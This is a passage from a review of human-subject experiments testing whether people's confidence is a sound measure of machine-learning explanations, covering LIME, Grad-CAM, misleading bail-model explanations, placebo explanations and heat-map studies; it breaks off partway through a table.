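A word's weight also depends on how quickly closeness falls off as words are deleted. In the complaints example, the probability stayed high until both "late" and "broken" were gone. If all four versions of the message (complete, without one word or the other, and without both) count equally, the formula gives "late" a weight of 0.38, the same as the Shapley calculation. If each deleted word halves a copy's importance, the weight is 0.26. If each deletion cuts the importance to a tenth, it is about 0.09. All three fits are correct, but they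 cover neighbourhoods of different sizes.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge other limits of LIME. A model that labels sepia photographs "retro" is responding to the tone of the whole picture, and no selection of patches can show that. A simple formula may also fit the model badly even close to the input, but LIME can measure how badly and could warn the user.

### Choosing between two classifiers

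In the first experiment, people chose between two classifiers that sorted newsgroup messages (posts to online discussion groups) into Christianity and atheism. The researchers trained one on the original messages, which contained many accidental clues. The word "Posting", part of the email header, appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. Ribeiro says in the Data Skeptic podcast episode *Trusting Machine Learning Models with LIME* that the name Keith appeared in 12% of the atheism messages but did not appear in the Christianity group. The researchers removed many of these clues before training the second classifier.

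They then collected 819 web pages on each side to find out which classifier would work elsewhere.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who went by test accuracy would have chosen the first classifier, which did little better than a coin toss on the web pages.

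The participants were crowd workers who knew a little about religion and weren't experts in machine learning. Each worker saw up to six messages, with up to six words that were important to each classifier shown side by side, and said which classifier they thought would do best in the real world. There were four settings, with 100 workers in each. The explanations came from either LIME or a greedy method, which repeatedly removes the most influential word until the prediction flips. The messages were chosen either at random or by submodular pick, which looks for a few messages whose explanations together cover as many of the important words as possible.

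Most workers chose the better classifier in all four settings. They did better with selected messages than with random ones, and better with LIME than with the greedy method. Ribeiro and colleagues show the rates in a bar chart. Grassal's student seminar report, *Interpreting Machine Learning Models via Local Linear Approximations* (2018), gives a second-hand and probably approximate figure of 90% for the best setting. Most workers said they made their choice because one classifier clearly used more meaningful words.

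No group chose without explanations, but workers could have learned little from the messages alone about which classifier to prefer, so 50% is a reasonable guess for their success rate without explanations. The rate with explanations was far higher, near 90%.

The greedy method's success is harder to explain, because it did poorly in the paper's simulations. In these, the researchers marked a random quarter of the words as untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those words changed it. A simulated user who knew which words were marked then used the explanations to decide which predictions to trust. On a 100-point score that penalises both too much trust and too little, LIME got between 92 and 97, while the greedy method got between 45 and 58. Yet most real workers chose the better classifier with either method. Even a fairly crude explanation is enough when one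 classifier's list is about religion and the other's is scraps of email header.

The choice of messages also affects what people conclude. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) applied LIME to a classifier that separated messages about electronics from messages about cryptography with 92% accuracy. For one message, LIME picked out "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom", which the paper describes as relevant words that make the model seem very credible. For another, the words were uninformative. Someone who saw only one of these explanations could trust or distrust the classifier depending on which one it was. But Netcom was an internet provider and "Sternlight" looks like a surname, so two of the three words in the first explanation may also be poor evidence of a message's topic.

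A choice between two classifiers also shows only which one people trust *more*. The better one still misclassified 31% of the web pages, and workers who picked it may have trusted it far too much.

### Letting people act on their distrust

In a second experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to repair the worse classifier. Each worker saw ten messages with ten words highlighted in each, and marked the words that the classifier shouldn't use. The researchers then retrained the classifier without those words. Ten workers produced ten new classifiers, five more workers did the same for each of these, and after a third round there were 250. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average.

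Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers didn't know those pages existed. With submodular pick, each sequence of workers removed about 200 words in total, and at least half of the workers agreed on 174 of those words.

The researchers did not need to ask these workers how confident they were. The workers distrusted particular words, the researchers acted on that distrust, and results on the web pages showed that the workers were largely right. This is the kind of task the δ definition requires, because accuracy can be used to measure error before and after.

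### Wolves, huskies and snow

For the third experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf was in snow and no husky was. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

They showed ten of its outputs to 27 people with training in machine learning. Eight were correct. In the other two, the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The researchers asked whether participants trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they showed the same photographs with LIME explanations, which greyed out everything except the most important patches, and asked the same questions. Three evaluators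 read the answers and decided by majority whether each person had named snow or the background.

The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named the snow rose from 12 to 25. In the podcast interview, Ribeiro recalls the reasons people came up with on their own, such as something in the wolf's eyes or the husky's nose.

Mueller and colleagues list mental models, meaning users' pictures of how a system works, as "not evaluated" in these experiments. That seems too strict, because asking users how the classifier tells the animals apart tests their mental models. This question also gives the study its best result. Trust can fall for many reasons, but it is much easier to believe that the explanation caused the drop when people can also correctly say what is wrong with the model.

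The study had no control group, and Mueller and colleagues urge researchers in the field to report their control conditions in full. An obvious control would have been a second group that looked at the same ten photographs twice without explanations. Twelve people had spotted the snow the first time, and a few more might have done so on a second look. Asking people the same question twice can also make them think their first answer was wrong. If exactly seven people changed their minds about trust, all in the same direction, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result about once in 64 tries. So the drop in trust is probably real, but some of it may come from the repeated question. A second look seems less likely to explain why the number who named the snow more than doubled.

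The researchers also never showed anyone a false explanation. If LIME had wrongly highlighted the animals' ears and muzzles, the ten who trusted the classifier might have gone on trusting it, and some of the other 17 might have joined them. Davis and colleagues cite one experiment that comes closer to testing this, in which participants saw groups of decision trees explained through simplified models. When the explanations were very unsound, participants found them more demanding and lost trust in them. This result is encouraging, but it only concerns very unsound explanations.

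The flaw was also easy to recognise once LIME had highlighted the snow, because snow is obviously not part of a wolf. Later studies have found that users often miss flaws they don't know to look for.

### A good explanation with a bad score

The husky study makes it easy to test the proposal to use confidence as the metric, because its results can be converted into a δ, the error after the explanation divided by the error before it. The value of δ depends on what counts as an error.

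| What counts as an error | Before | After | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not trusting the classifier | 17 of 27 | 24 of 27 | 1.41 |
| Trusting the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 | 0.30 |
| Not naming the snow | 15 of 27 | 2 of 27 | 0.13 |

The second and third rows show that the explanations did what they were meant to do. The first row follows the 2017 suggestion that the implicit metric is human confidence in the complex model, and on that measure LIME made things 41% worse. A useless explanation that changed nobody's mind would score better, with a δ of 1.

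Dhurandhar and colleagues' other wording, confidence in the explanation *method*, might have given a better score here, though nobody asked the participants how much they trusted LIME. A small pilot study in *LIMEtree* (2020) suggests that this wording would also have problems. The paper introduces a variant of LIME that fits a decision tree, and volunteers answered questions using explanations from both methods. All the volunteers found LIME's explanations easy or very easy to use, but they performed worse with LIME than with the trees. The paper concludes that they were overconfident about LIME.

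### Which direction should confidence move?

The obvious fix is to reward explanations that move trust towards the right level. Suppose the complaints classifier gets 70% of new messages right, and the employee believes it gets 90% right. She sees an explanation with the order number at the top and lowers her estimate to 75%. Her error falls from 20 points to 5, so δ is 0.25.

This measure has the right sign, but it requires someone to know the 70%. Ribeiro and colleagues knew that the husky classifier was bad because they had built it to be bad. For the newsgroup classifiers, they had to collect 1,638 labelled web pages, and their simulated user needed a list of the untrustworthy words. A shop that knew this much could judge its classifier directly, without asking how the employee feels about it. So the repaired measure can't be used in the situation for which Dhurandhar and colleagues suggested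 confidence, where there is nothing else to score.

Researchers can still test an explanation method in advance by trying it on models with planted faults, and then apply it to models they know less about. How far the results carry over depends on whether the faults in those models resemble the planted ones.

A test of whether explanations change trust for good reason needs good models as well as bad ones. The husky experiment used only a bad classifier, and the number of people who trusted it fell from 10 to 3 after they saw LIME's explanations. The study can't rule out that LIME simply made people more suspicious, and that their trust in a sound classifier would have fallen just as much.

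Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. Sometimes trust in one should rise while trust in the other falls. In one of their examples, an image network labelled an acoustic guitar as an electric one, and LIME highlighted the fretboard, which looks much the same on both. Ribeiro told Data Skeptic that he still trusted the model because he could see it doing sensible things. That is a reasonable view of the network, but a user should still have rejected the label. A single question about trust would mix up these two judgements.

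### Rating two image networks from their heat maps

*Grad-CAM* (2016) tested trust with a design that avoids some of these difficulties. Grad-CAM explains image networks by producing a coarse heat map of the picture. It calculates how strongly the score for a class, such as "cat", responds to each pattern detected in the network's last convolutional layer, then uses those responses as weights to combine the maps of where the patterns occur. A sharper version, Guided Grad-CAM, multiplies the heat map by the detailed image from an older method, guided backpropagation.

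The researchers compared two networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet. VGG-16 was known to be more reliable, scoring 79.09 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy, against 69.20 for AlexNet. They used only images that both networks had labelled correctly. For each image, they showed crowd workers, 54 in all, one visualization from each network along with the predicted object. The workers rated the networks' relative reliability on a scale from −2 to +2, without knowing which was which. The average rating favoured VGG-16 by 1.00 with guided backpropagation and by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

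This setup partly makes up for the missing control group. Both networks had given the same correct answer, and the researchers swapped their positions at random, so workers without visualizations would have had no reason to prefer either and should have averaged about zero. The workers who saw the visualizations therefore got something useful from them.

What they got is less clear, because there was only one pair of networks. VGG-16's pictures may simply look neater, and people may have rated the neatness. Another experiment in the same paper gives some grounds for suspicion. A group of 43 workers saw visualizations of photographs that contained two kinds of object, and had to say which object each visualization was about. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and only 44.44% with guided backpropagation. Yet guided backpropagation was enough to put VGG-16 a full point ahead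 on reliability. People apparently formed a correct view of the network from a kind of picture that often failed to tell them what it was explaining. (The comparison isn't exact, since workers in the reliability study were told the object.)

The researchers tested faithfulness separately, without human ratings. They masked patches of each image, recorded how much the network's score changed, and checked whether the patches that changed it most were also the highlighted ones. The rank correlation, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. So Guided Grad-CAM, which did better on trust, was also more faithful, although 0.261 is not high. Nobody could have worked out which method was more faithful from the workers' ratings.

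The same paper describes a case where losing confidence led to a better model. A classifier that distinguished doctors from nurses did well on images from the search engine that had supplied its training data, but got only 82% right on a separate test. Grad-CAM showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added images of female doctors and male nurses and retrained the classifier, which then got 90% right. This is one example without a control, but the higher accuracy suggests that the diagnosis was probably right.

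Later papers kept the name of the trust test but dropped the part that made it informative. In *Grad-CAM++* (2017), 13 people with no knowledge of deep learning compared heat maps for 250 images and chose the one that best described the object. Grad-CAM++ got about 44% of the vote and Grad-CAM about 22%, and the two were roughly equal in the remaining cases. *SS-CAM* (2020) asked ten people to choose among six heat maps, and one version of its own method came first with 20.60%, against 9.76% for Grad-CAM. In a separate test of how well the maps located the object, that version came last of the six by a tiny margin.

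Both papers report these votes as evidence of human trust. But all the maps in each study came from one network, VGG-16, so there was no better network to identify and no vote could be wrong. Even if VGG-16 had relied on the background, a map that neatly outlined the dog would probably have won.

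## Experiments with misleading, random and empty explanations

The participants in the husky experiment saw only explanations that were broadly true of the classifier. Other researchers have kept the model the same, made the explanation false, random or empty, and checked whether people's confidence falls, as it should if confidence is a good measure of explanations. Most of these experiments concern the first sense of "correct", whether the explanation is true of the model.

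### A bail classifier with race and gender left out

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) set out to make people trust a classifier they would reject if they knew how it worked. The classifier predicted whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The data covered about 32,000 defendants from US state courts, with 37 features for each, such as age, race, current offence and whether the person paid rent.

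The researchers recruited 47 law students, whom they call domain experts. Sixteen said they knew the bail process in depth, and the other 31 said they were at least somewhat familiar with it. In a first survey, the students marked which features a bail model should use or leave out. They most wanted to include past time in jail and past failures to appear in court, and to leave out race and gender.

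Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a classifier that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring jail records and missed court dates. It was a set of nested if-then rules, one of which labelled African American men who didn't pay rent as risky. It got 83% of held-out cases right. Because the rules were readable, the researchers could also show them to people and ask what they thought of the classifier.

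They created the explanations by adapting MUSE, a method that searches for a short set of rules that agrees with a complex model as often as possible. They removed every candidate rule that mentioned a banned feature and gave extra credit for each desired feature that appeared. By changing which features were banned or desired, they produced three explanations of the same classifier, all with fidelity above 97%.

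In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the classifier or one of the explanations, chosen at random. They answered a yes-or-no question about whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail record and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
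| Explanation with both pairs | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with neither pair | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with the desired pair only | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Students who saw the last explanation were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier as students who saw the classifier itself. The researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but the warning evidently had little effect.

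The ratio of 9.8 is imprecise because the groups were small. The paper doesn't give the group sizes, but 41 people in four groups makes about ten in each, and the rates fit 1 student out of 11 and 8 out of 9. One more yes in the first group would have lowered the ratio to 4.9. Still, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand tries.

Leaving out race and gender seems to have increased trust, and the students' reasons for their answers support this. The paper suggests that adding the desired features increased trust further, from 70% to 88%. In groups this small, that is a difference of one or two people, which is too few to establish an effect.

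The experiment also lacked a group that saw neither the classifier nor an explanation, so we can't tell how much the false explanations raised trust and how much the true rules lowered it. Either way, a researcher who ranked the four descriptions by human confidence would put the most misleading one first. If we take the students who saw the classifier as the "before" group and count distrust as the error, the error falls from 10 in 11 to 1 in 9. The misleading explanation therefore gets an excellent δ of 0.12, even though it hides what the classifier does.

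### How an explanation can match every output and still mislead

Fidelity doesn't protect against this, because two features that are correlated in the data can replace each other in a rule. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with a simple case. Suppose each person has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which are always equal. People want a model to use x₁ but object if it uses x₂. The classifier outputs 1 whenever x₂ is zero or more, but the explanation is that it outputs 1 whenever x₁ is zero or more.

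The rule and the classifier agree on every person, so fidelity is 100%, but the explanation names the wrong feature. The error would show only if someone changed x₂ and left x₁ alone, because the classifier's output could then change while the rule's stayed the same. Checking more cases can't reveal the error if x₁ and x₂ never differ in the data.

Real features are rarely perfect copies of each other, but a postcode, for example, may be a good enough guide to race. A second theorem gives a condition under which an imperfect substitute will do. A misleading explanation is available if

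D + 2R + A ≤ T

where D is how often the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the classifier, R is how often the best model without the banned features disagrees with it, A is the extra disagreement from explaining that substitute model in acceptable terms, and T is the most disagreement that users will tolerate.

Suppose D is 1%, R is 2% and A is 1%. The unrestricted explanation disagrees with the classifier on 1% of cases, and the substitute disagrees with the classifier on 2%, so the unrestricted explanation disagrees with the substitute on at most 3%. The best explanation of the substitute therefore also disagrees with it on at most 3%, and removing the banned features raises this to at most 4%. Adding the substitute's 2% disagreement with the classifier gives at most 6% for the acceptable explanation, which passes if users tolerate 10%.

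This condition fails when the permitted features carry too little information about the banned ones. But a developer who wanted to hide the use of race could often find permitted features that carry enough, and an honest developer could also produce an explanation that omits race by accident. Several explanations of one model can have high fidelity and look quite different, and a developer who keeps the one users like best may well choose the one without race.

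Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest letting users ask questions. The six students who had not taken part in the main experiment used MUSE interactively, so they could ask how the classifier treated defendants of different races. Only one of them then trusted the classifier. This is encouraging, but MUSE answers such a question by dividing its rules by race, so race appears on the screen even if the model doesn't use it. Nobody ran the same test with a fair classifier, which the students might have rejected too.

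### Random heat maps for an age-guessing network

The law students could not tell what was missing from their explanations. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested explanations with faults that anyone could see. They asked 1,058 crowd workers to guess people's ages from photographs and offered a bonus to the best guessers. Most of the workers also saw a neural network's guess, and some saw a heat map of the pixels that supposedly mattered to it.

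The network's guesses were the same for everyone, but the heat maps came from three sources:

- **Strong** maps came from the network itself and mostly highlighted the eyes, lines on the face, and the mouth and nose.
- **Spurious** maps came from a second network. Its training photographs had backgrounds whose brightness depended on the person's age, so these maps often highlighted the background as well as the face.
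- **Random** maps had nothing to do with either network and highlighted patches near the edge of the photograph.

The researchers measured trust as the distance between a worker's guess and the network's guess, which this report calls reliance. Neither kind of faulty map changed this distance significantly compared with showing only the network's guess. Accuracy hardly changed either. Workers were off by an average of 10.0 years without help and 8.4 years with the network's guess. The average error was 8.0 years with strong maps added and 8.7 with random maps added, and these differences were not significant. It was also 8.0 years when the network was introduced as a fallible teammate called Pat, with a cartoon robot.

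Afterwards, workers rated how easy the explanations were to understand and how reasonable they seemed. Strong maps got 5.37 out of 7, spurious maps 5.05 and random maps 4.71. These ratings are about the explanations, not the network, and each combines two questions. They are in the right order, so the workers did notice some difference between the maps. But researchers who test a new explanation method often have only one average, and from 4.71 alone they could easily conclude that people found the explanations fairly reasonable.

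Some comments show that workers noticed the fault but still relied on the network's guesses. One wrote that the network did a poor job of recognising faces, but that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". This isn't foolish, since the network's guesses were useful and a random map is no evidence about the network. But the workers didn't know that the maps were random. Someone who believed that the network had guessed an age from the background should have trusted it less, while someone who thought the map was broken had no reason to. We can't tell from the distance between guesses which of these a worker believed.

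The strong maps may also have helped workers too little for their quality to matter. When workers saw a strong map without the network's guess, their average error was 9.7 years, barely better than the 10.0 without any help. If true maps give people little useful information, replacing them with random ones can't remove much.

### What a non-significant result allows

The difference in trust was not statistically significant, meaning it was small enough, or the data noisy enough, that chance could plausibly have produced it. This doesn't prove that faulty explanations don't reduce trust.

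The ranges of plausible effects are more informative. On average, random maps moved people's guesses 0.5 years further from the network's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 years closer to 1.5 years further away. Spurious maps also moved guesses an estimated 0.5 years further away, while strong maps moved them 0.4 years closer. These estimates are in the direction one would hope for. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that effects at the ends of these ranges could be sizable, at 30 to 40% of the baseline distance in their statistical model.

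They calculated that the number of guesses they collected gave them a 93% chance of detecting a one-year difference. But they based this on earlier data about people's guesses, and the results on trust were noisier. Judging from the width of the interval for random maps, the chance of detecting a one-year drop in trust was closer to 60%, and their correction for multiple comparisons would have lowered it further.

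To conclude that trust did *not* fall, a researcher needs to decide how large a fall would matter and then show that the data exclude it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a non-inferiority test, which checks whether any loss is smaller than a margin set in advance. For the random maps, the result depends on the margin, because the data exclude a two-year fall in trust but not a one-year fall. The reasonable conclusion is that obviously wrong heat maps didn't make people abandon the network, though they may have made them rely on it somewhat less.

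### Explanations that contain no information

A well-known experiment suggested that people may respond to being given a reason while paying little attention to what it is. Langer and colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let them go first. When the request was small, 60% agreed if they heard no reason, and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which applies to anyone using a photocopier.

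In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested placebo explanations in a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten saw no explanations, and ten saw placebo explanations, such as a note that the app needed certain details because the algorithm required them. The other ten saw fuller explanations, which mentioned factors such as calorie needs and body mass index and gave the system's certainty about each recommendation.

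| | No explanation | Placebo | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Agreed that they felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the recommended salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The placebo group scored slightly higher than the full-explanation group on feeling that they had understood. The placebos contained no information about the processing, so their feeling of understanding can't have come from knowledge of it.

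Eiband and colleagues describe their results without testing them for significance, because the groups were so small. Even so, a gap between 2 of 10 and 9 of 10 would occur by chance less than once in a hundred tries. The evidence that placebos worked as well as full explanations is much weaker. Six people in the full-explanation group strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three in the placebo group, and ten people per group is far too few to tell whether that difference is real.

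The placebos also weren't entirely empty. One told users that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. That reason is worthless, but the claim that salad was the best choice is information, and some people in the placebo group mentioned it when they explained their decisions. A stricter placebo would have left it out. The app was a mock-up with no algorithm behind it, so the full explanations were invented too, and the study compares almost empty stories with detailed ones.

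Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare new explanations with placebos as well as with no explanation. This is good advice for anyone who uses confidence as a measure. Suppose the complaints classifier's word list raises the employee's trust from 5 to 8, but the placebo note "the classifier analysed the words in this message" raises it from 5 to 7.5. The information in the list can then account for only half a point of the rise.

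### Explanations of wrong outputs

Explanations can also lead people to give an output more weight than it deserves. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate six job applicants using CVs and a system's scores. Three scores were accurate and the other three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw explanations of the scores.

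Participants trusted the system less when its scores were wrong, and moved further away from those scores than from accurate ones. But participants who saw explanations stayed closer to the wrong scores than those who didn't. For accurate scores, explanations made little difference. The researchers had expected explanations to make wrong scores easier to spot, since people could compare the stated reasons with the CV.

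This experiment changed whether the outputs were true of the world (the second sense of "correct"), not whether the explanations were true of the system. It still matters for the confidence metric, because if we had measured only how closely people followed the system, we would have credited the explanations with an improvement when people were only sticking to wrong scores.

*Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), an online experiment with 162 participants, deals with a similar danger in tasks where users can hardly judge the output. It points out that even an accurate explanation method may produce misleading explanations when the system itself has gone wrong. Baer and colleagues list it among several studies in which incorrect explanations increased trust.

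### When people did react to bad explanations

However, people don't accept every explanation. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had 60 students review 40 pictures that a simulated classifier had labelled as cats or dogs. The labels were 95% accurate for half of the students and 70% accurate for the rest. Within each half, a third saw no explanations, a third saw boxes around distinguishing features such as ears and snouts, and a third saw boxes around trees or nondescript patches of fur.

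The students then saw 50 new pictures and predicted whether the classifier would label each one correctly. Those who had seen the poor boxes expected significantly more mistakes than either of the other groups, at both levels of accuracy. The boxes affected what they believed about the classifier's accuracy even though they could easily tell cats from dogs and so check every label. When asked to estimate the accuracy as a percentage, they also gave lower figures than students who had seen no explanations. Good boxes didn't make students think the classifier was more accurate, on either measure, than students who had seen no explanations did.

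Nourani and colleagues made bad explanations much harder to overlook than the age-guessing study did. They first tested the boxes on 14 other people and revised or dropped any that people didn't clearly see as good or bad. During the experiment, students also had to rate 40 explanations in a row on how well each accounted for the label.

But this experiment tested plausibility. The researchers drew the boxes by hand, and there was no real classifier for the boxes to explain, correctly or incorrectly. As Nourani and colleagues point out, a model might really use a patch of grass to identify a dog, and an explanation that highlighted the grass would then be accurate. The students' reaction suggests that such an explanation would lower their estimate of a model's accuracy even after they had just seen it get 38 out of 40 labels right.

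*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) varied fidelity instead. Participants played a social media administrator who used classifiers of different accuracy to find offensive tweets. With a classifier of medium accuracy, low-fidelity explanations reduced trust and high-fidelity ones didn't, as a supporter of the confidence metric would hope. With the most accurate classifier, though, any explanation reduced trust, even high-fidelity ones, so choosing by the confidence metric would have meant giving no explanation. Perhaps people who had seen mostly correct outputs were put off by seeing how the classifier reached them.

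Noticing that an explanation is bad also does not necessarily protect people from it. Baer and colleagues describe three experiments in which people identified birds, recognised architectural styles or solved logic puzzles with AI support. Deliberately wrong explanations made their answers worse in all three, even though people can catch mistakes in these tasks by looking or reasoning for themselves. In the bird study, non-experts' answers suffered most. In the architecture study, people also did worse when they later worked alone, apparently because the false explanations had taught them something wrong.

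### Making an explanation worse by degrees

Most of these experiments compare a good explanation with a terrible one. Real explanation methods are more likely to be somewhat wrong, and their errors may not be visible. Baer and colleagues therefore tested four levels of correctness, using explanations that looked equally convincing at every level.

Their 200 participants saw wiggly curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each curve contained an added peak for class A or an added valley for class B. The random wiggles were of a similar size, so people needed the explanation, a heat map over part of the curve, to know where to look. In one group, the heat map covered the whole added peak or valley. In the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area was in the right place, without changing its colours or smoothness.

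Participants practised on 20 curves, seeing the AI's answer after each guess, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. This tests their understanding of the model, the third sense of "correct". Random guessing would get 50% right.

| Heat map in the right place | Correct predictions of the AI's answer | Described the AI's rule correctly | Agreed that they understood how the AI works |
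|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 | not stated |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 37% |

People's belief that they understood the AI fell as the explanations got worse, but not nearly enough to match their performance. When 55% of the heat map was in the right place, people did only 2.5 points better than guessing, compared with 19 points for a fully correct map. Yet more than a third of the people shown the 55% map still thought they understood how the AI worked. Nobody in the two worst groups got more than 75% of the predictions right.

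The ratings were also an unreliable guide to who had understood. With fully correct maps, people who rated the explanations highly tended to predict better, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43 for the five questions. With worse maps, the correlations mostly fell to around zero. A researcher who doesn't know whether an explanation is right therefore can't tell whether a high rating is a sign of understanding.

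The non-inferiority tests make some of the null results more useful here than in the age-guessing study. Going from 70% to 55% led to a loss of 1.9 points, and the data excluded a loss of 10 points or more, so there was no meaningful further drop. Going from 100% to 85% led to a loss of 6.6 points, but the plausible range ran from a loss of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues call this comparison inconclusive and don't claim that small errors are harmless.

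Many people's predictions were close to chance even with a perfect heat map, so a low score doesn't show that an explanation is false. Of the 23 people who predicted at least 80% correctly with such a map, only 12 described the rule correctly, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the user could say what the model is doing.

### When confidence falls with the explanation

Confidence fell most clearly when the explanation looked wrong to the people judging it. The students looking at cats and dogs saw that a box around a tree was a bad reason. The law students recognised race and gender at once, and they rejected the classifier even when the explanation also contained the features they wanted. When the explanation was faulty because it left something out, they had nothing to react to and trusted the classifier far more.

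A visible fault did not always stop people from relying on the network, though. The workers who guessed ages saw heat maps that highlighted walls and mostly kept using it, probably in part because its guesses sounded right. They also had to give an age, while Nourani and colleagues' students gave their opinion of the classifier's accuracy. People can think less of a network and still use its guess as a starting point, especially when their own guesses are off by ten years.

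How well people can check the output probably matters too, but the evidence on this is mixed. The students could check every label and still underestimated the classifier. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), however, people unsure whether they could solve a problem seemed most likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a short summary of the model's reasoning.

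Baer and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that confidence can fall when an explanation is false but looks fine. Participants could not see that a heat map was in the wrong place, but they had to use it to predict the AI's answers, and the practice round showed them when a prediction was wrong. This feedback probably lowered their confidence ratings, and it came from the kind of task that Dhurandhar and colleagues' definition requires. With such a task, a researcher can count the wrong predictions directly and has little need for the ratings.

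The studies compared here also differ in many other ways, including their pictures and participants. A better experiment would use both sound and unsound models, and would separately vary whether the explanation is true and whether it looks convincing. Baer and colleagues propose a partial version that independently varies whether the AI is correct and whether the explanation is correct. It would show whether people lose confidence in a model when a true explanation reveals a flaw, and whether they stay confident when a false explanation hides one.

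## Experiments that record confidence and performance together

Baer and colleagues also gave their participants a task, so they could tell that some participants' sense of understanding was misplaced. Other researchers have combined ratings and tasks to check whether the explanations people trust most also help them most. In most of these experiments, participants decide whether an output is true of the world (the second sense of "correct"). In others, they predict what the model will do (the third sense).

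### Judging the fat on a plate

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed 102 people photographs of 24 meals and asked whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients. Eighteen people worked alone, 19 saw answers from a simulated AI that was correct for three-quarters of the meals, and 65 saw the AI's answers with explanations.

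Each of the 65 people saw one kind of explanation for half of the meals and another kind for the rest. *Deductive* explanations listed the main ingredients that the AI had supposedly recognised. *Inductive* ones showed four other meals that it had supposedly put in the same category. Either kind could reveal a mistake. In one case the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and anyone who compared the example pictures with the plate could see this.

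| | Example pictures (inductive) | Ingredient lists (deductive) |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Trusted this version more | 35% | 65% |
| Preferred this version | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The three-point difference when the AI was right could easily be chance, but the 15-point difference when it was wrong probably isn't. A researcher who chose the explanations users trusted more would pick the ingredient lists, and users would then miss more of the AI's mistakes.

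The same experiment also has a result that supports the confidence metric. People who saw either kind of explanation trusted the AI more than those who saw only its answers (3.56 against 3.17), and they got more meals right (74% against 68%). This gain is less certain than it looks, because only 19 people saw answers without explanations, and the significance test seems to treat all 2,016 answers as independent although they came from 84 people. Even if the gain is real, trust only helped to distinguish explanations from no explanations. Dhurandhar and colleagues wanted the metric for ranking explanations, and the kind that produced more trust here was the worse one for catching mistakes.

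In their other online experiment, Buçinca and colleagues gave 183 people a simplified task of the kind that Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation. Participants saw each meal's true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. They got 64% right with both kinds of explanation, but 58% put more trust in the AI that showed example pictures, and 62% said they would prefer it for judging real meals. This was the reverse of the preference in the real task. By luck, it favoured the explanations that were better at exposing mistakes in that task, but the prediction scores didn't show this advantage. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

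They think the reversal comes from mental effort. Predicting the AI's answer requires studying the explanation, and participants found the ingredient lists more demanding, so they preferred the pictures. Someone who only has to judge a meal can skip the explanation, and may take a list of ingredients as a sign that the AI is knowledgeable about food. In a small follow-up consistent with this account, eleven people did the real task while thinking aloud, which made them pay attention to the explanations. Eight of them preferred the pictures, though chance alone would produce a result like this fairly often.

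### More acceptance or better acceptance

Trust ratings and counts of how often people accept a model's outputs can't show whether people are accepting the right ones. Suppose the complaints classifier labels 100 messages and gets 80 right. Without explanations, the employee accepts 70% of the correct labels and 70% of the wrong ones. Two explanation methods each raise the number of labels she accepts from 70 to 80.

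| | Correct labels accepted (of 80) | Wrong labels accepted (of 20) | Discrimination | Right final decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 | 14 | 0 points | 62 |
| Method A | 64 | 16 | 0 points | 68 |
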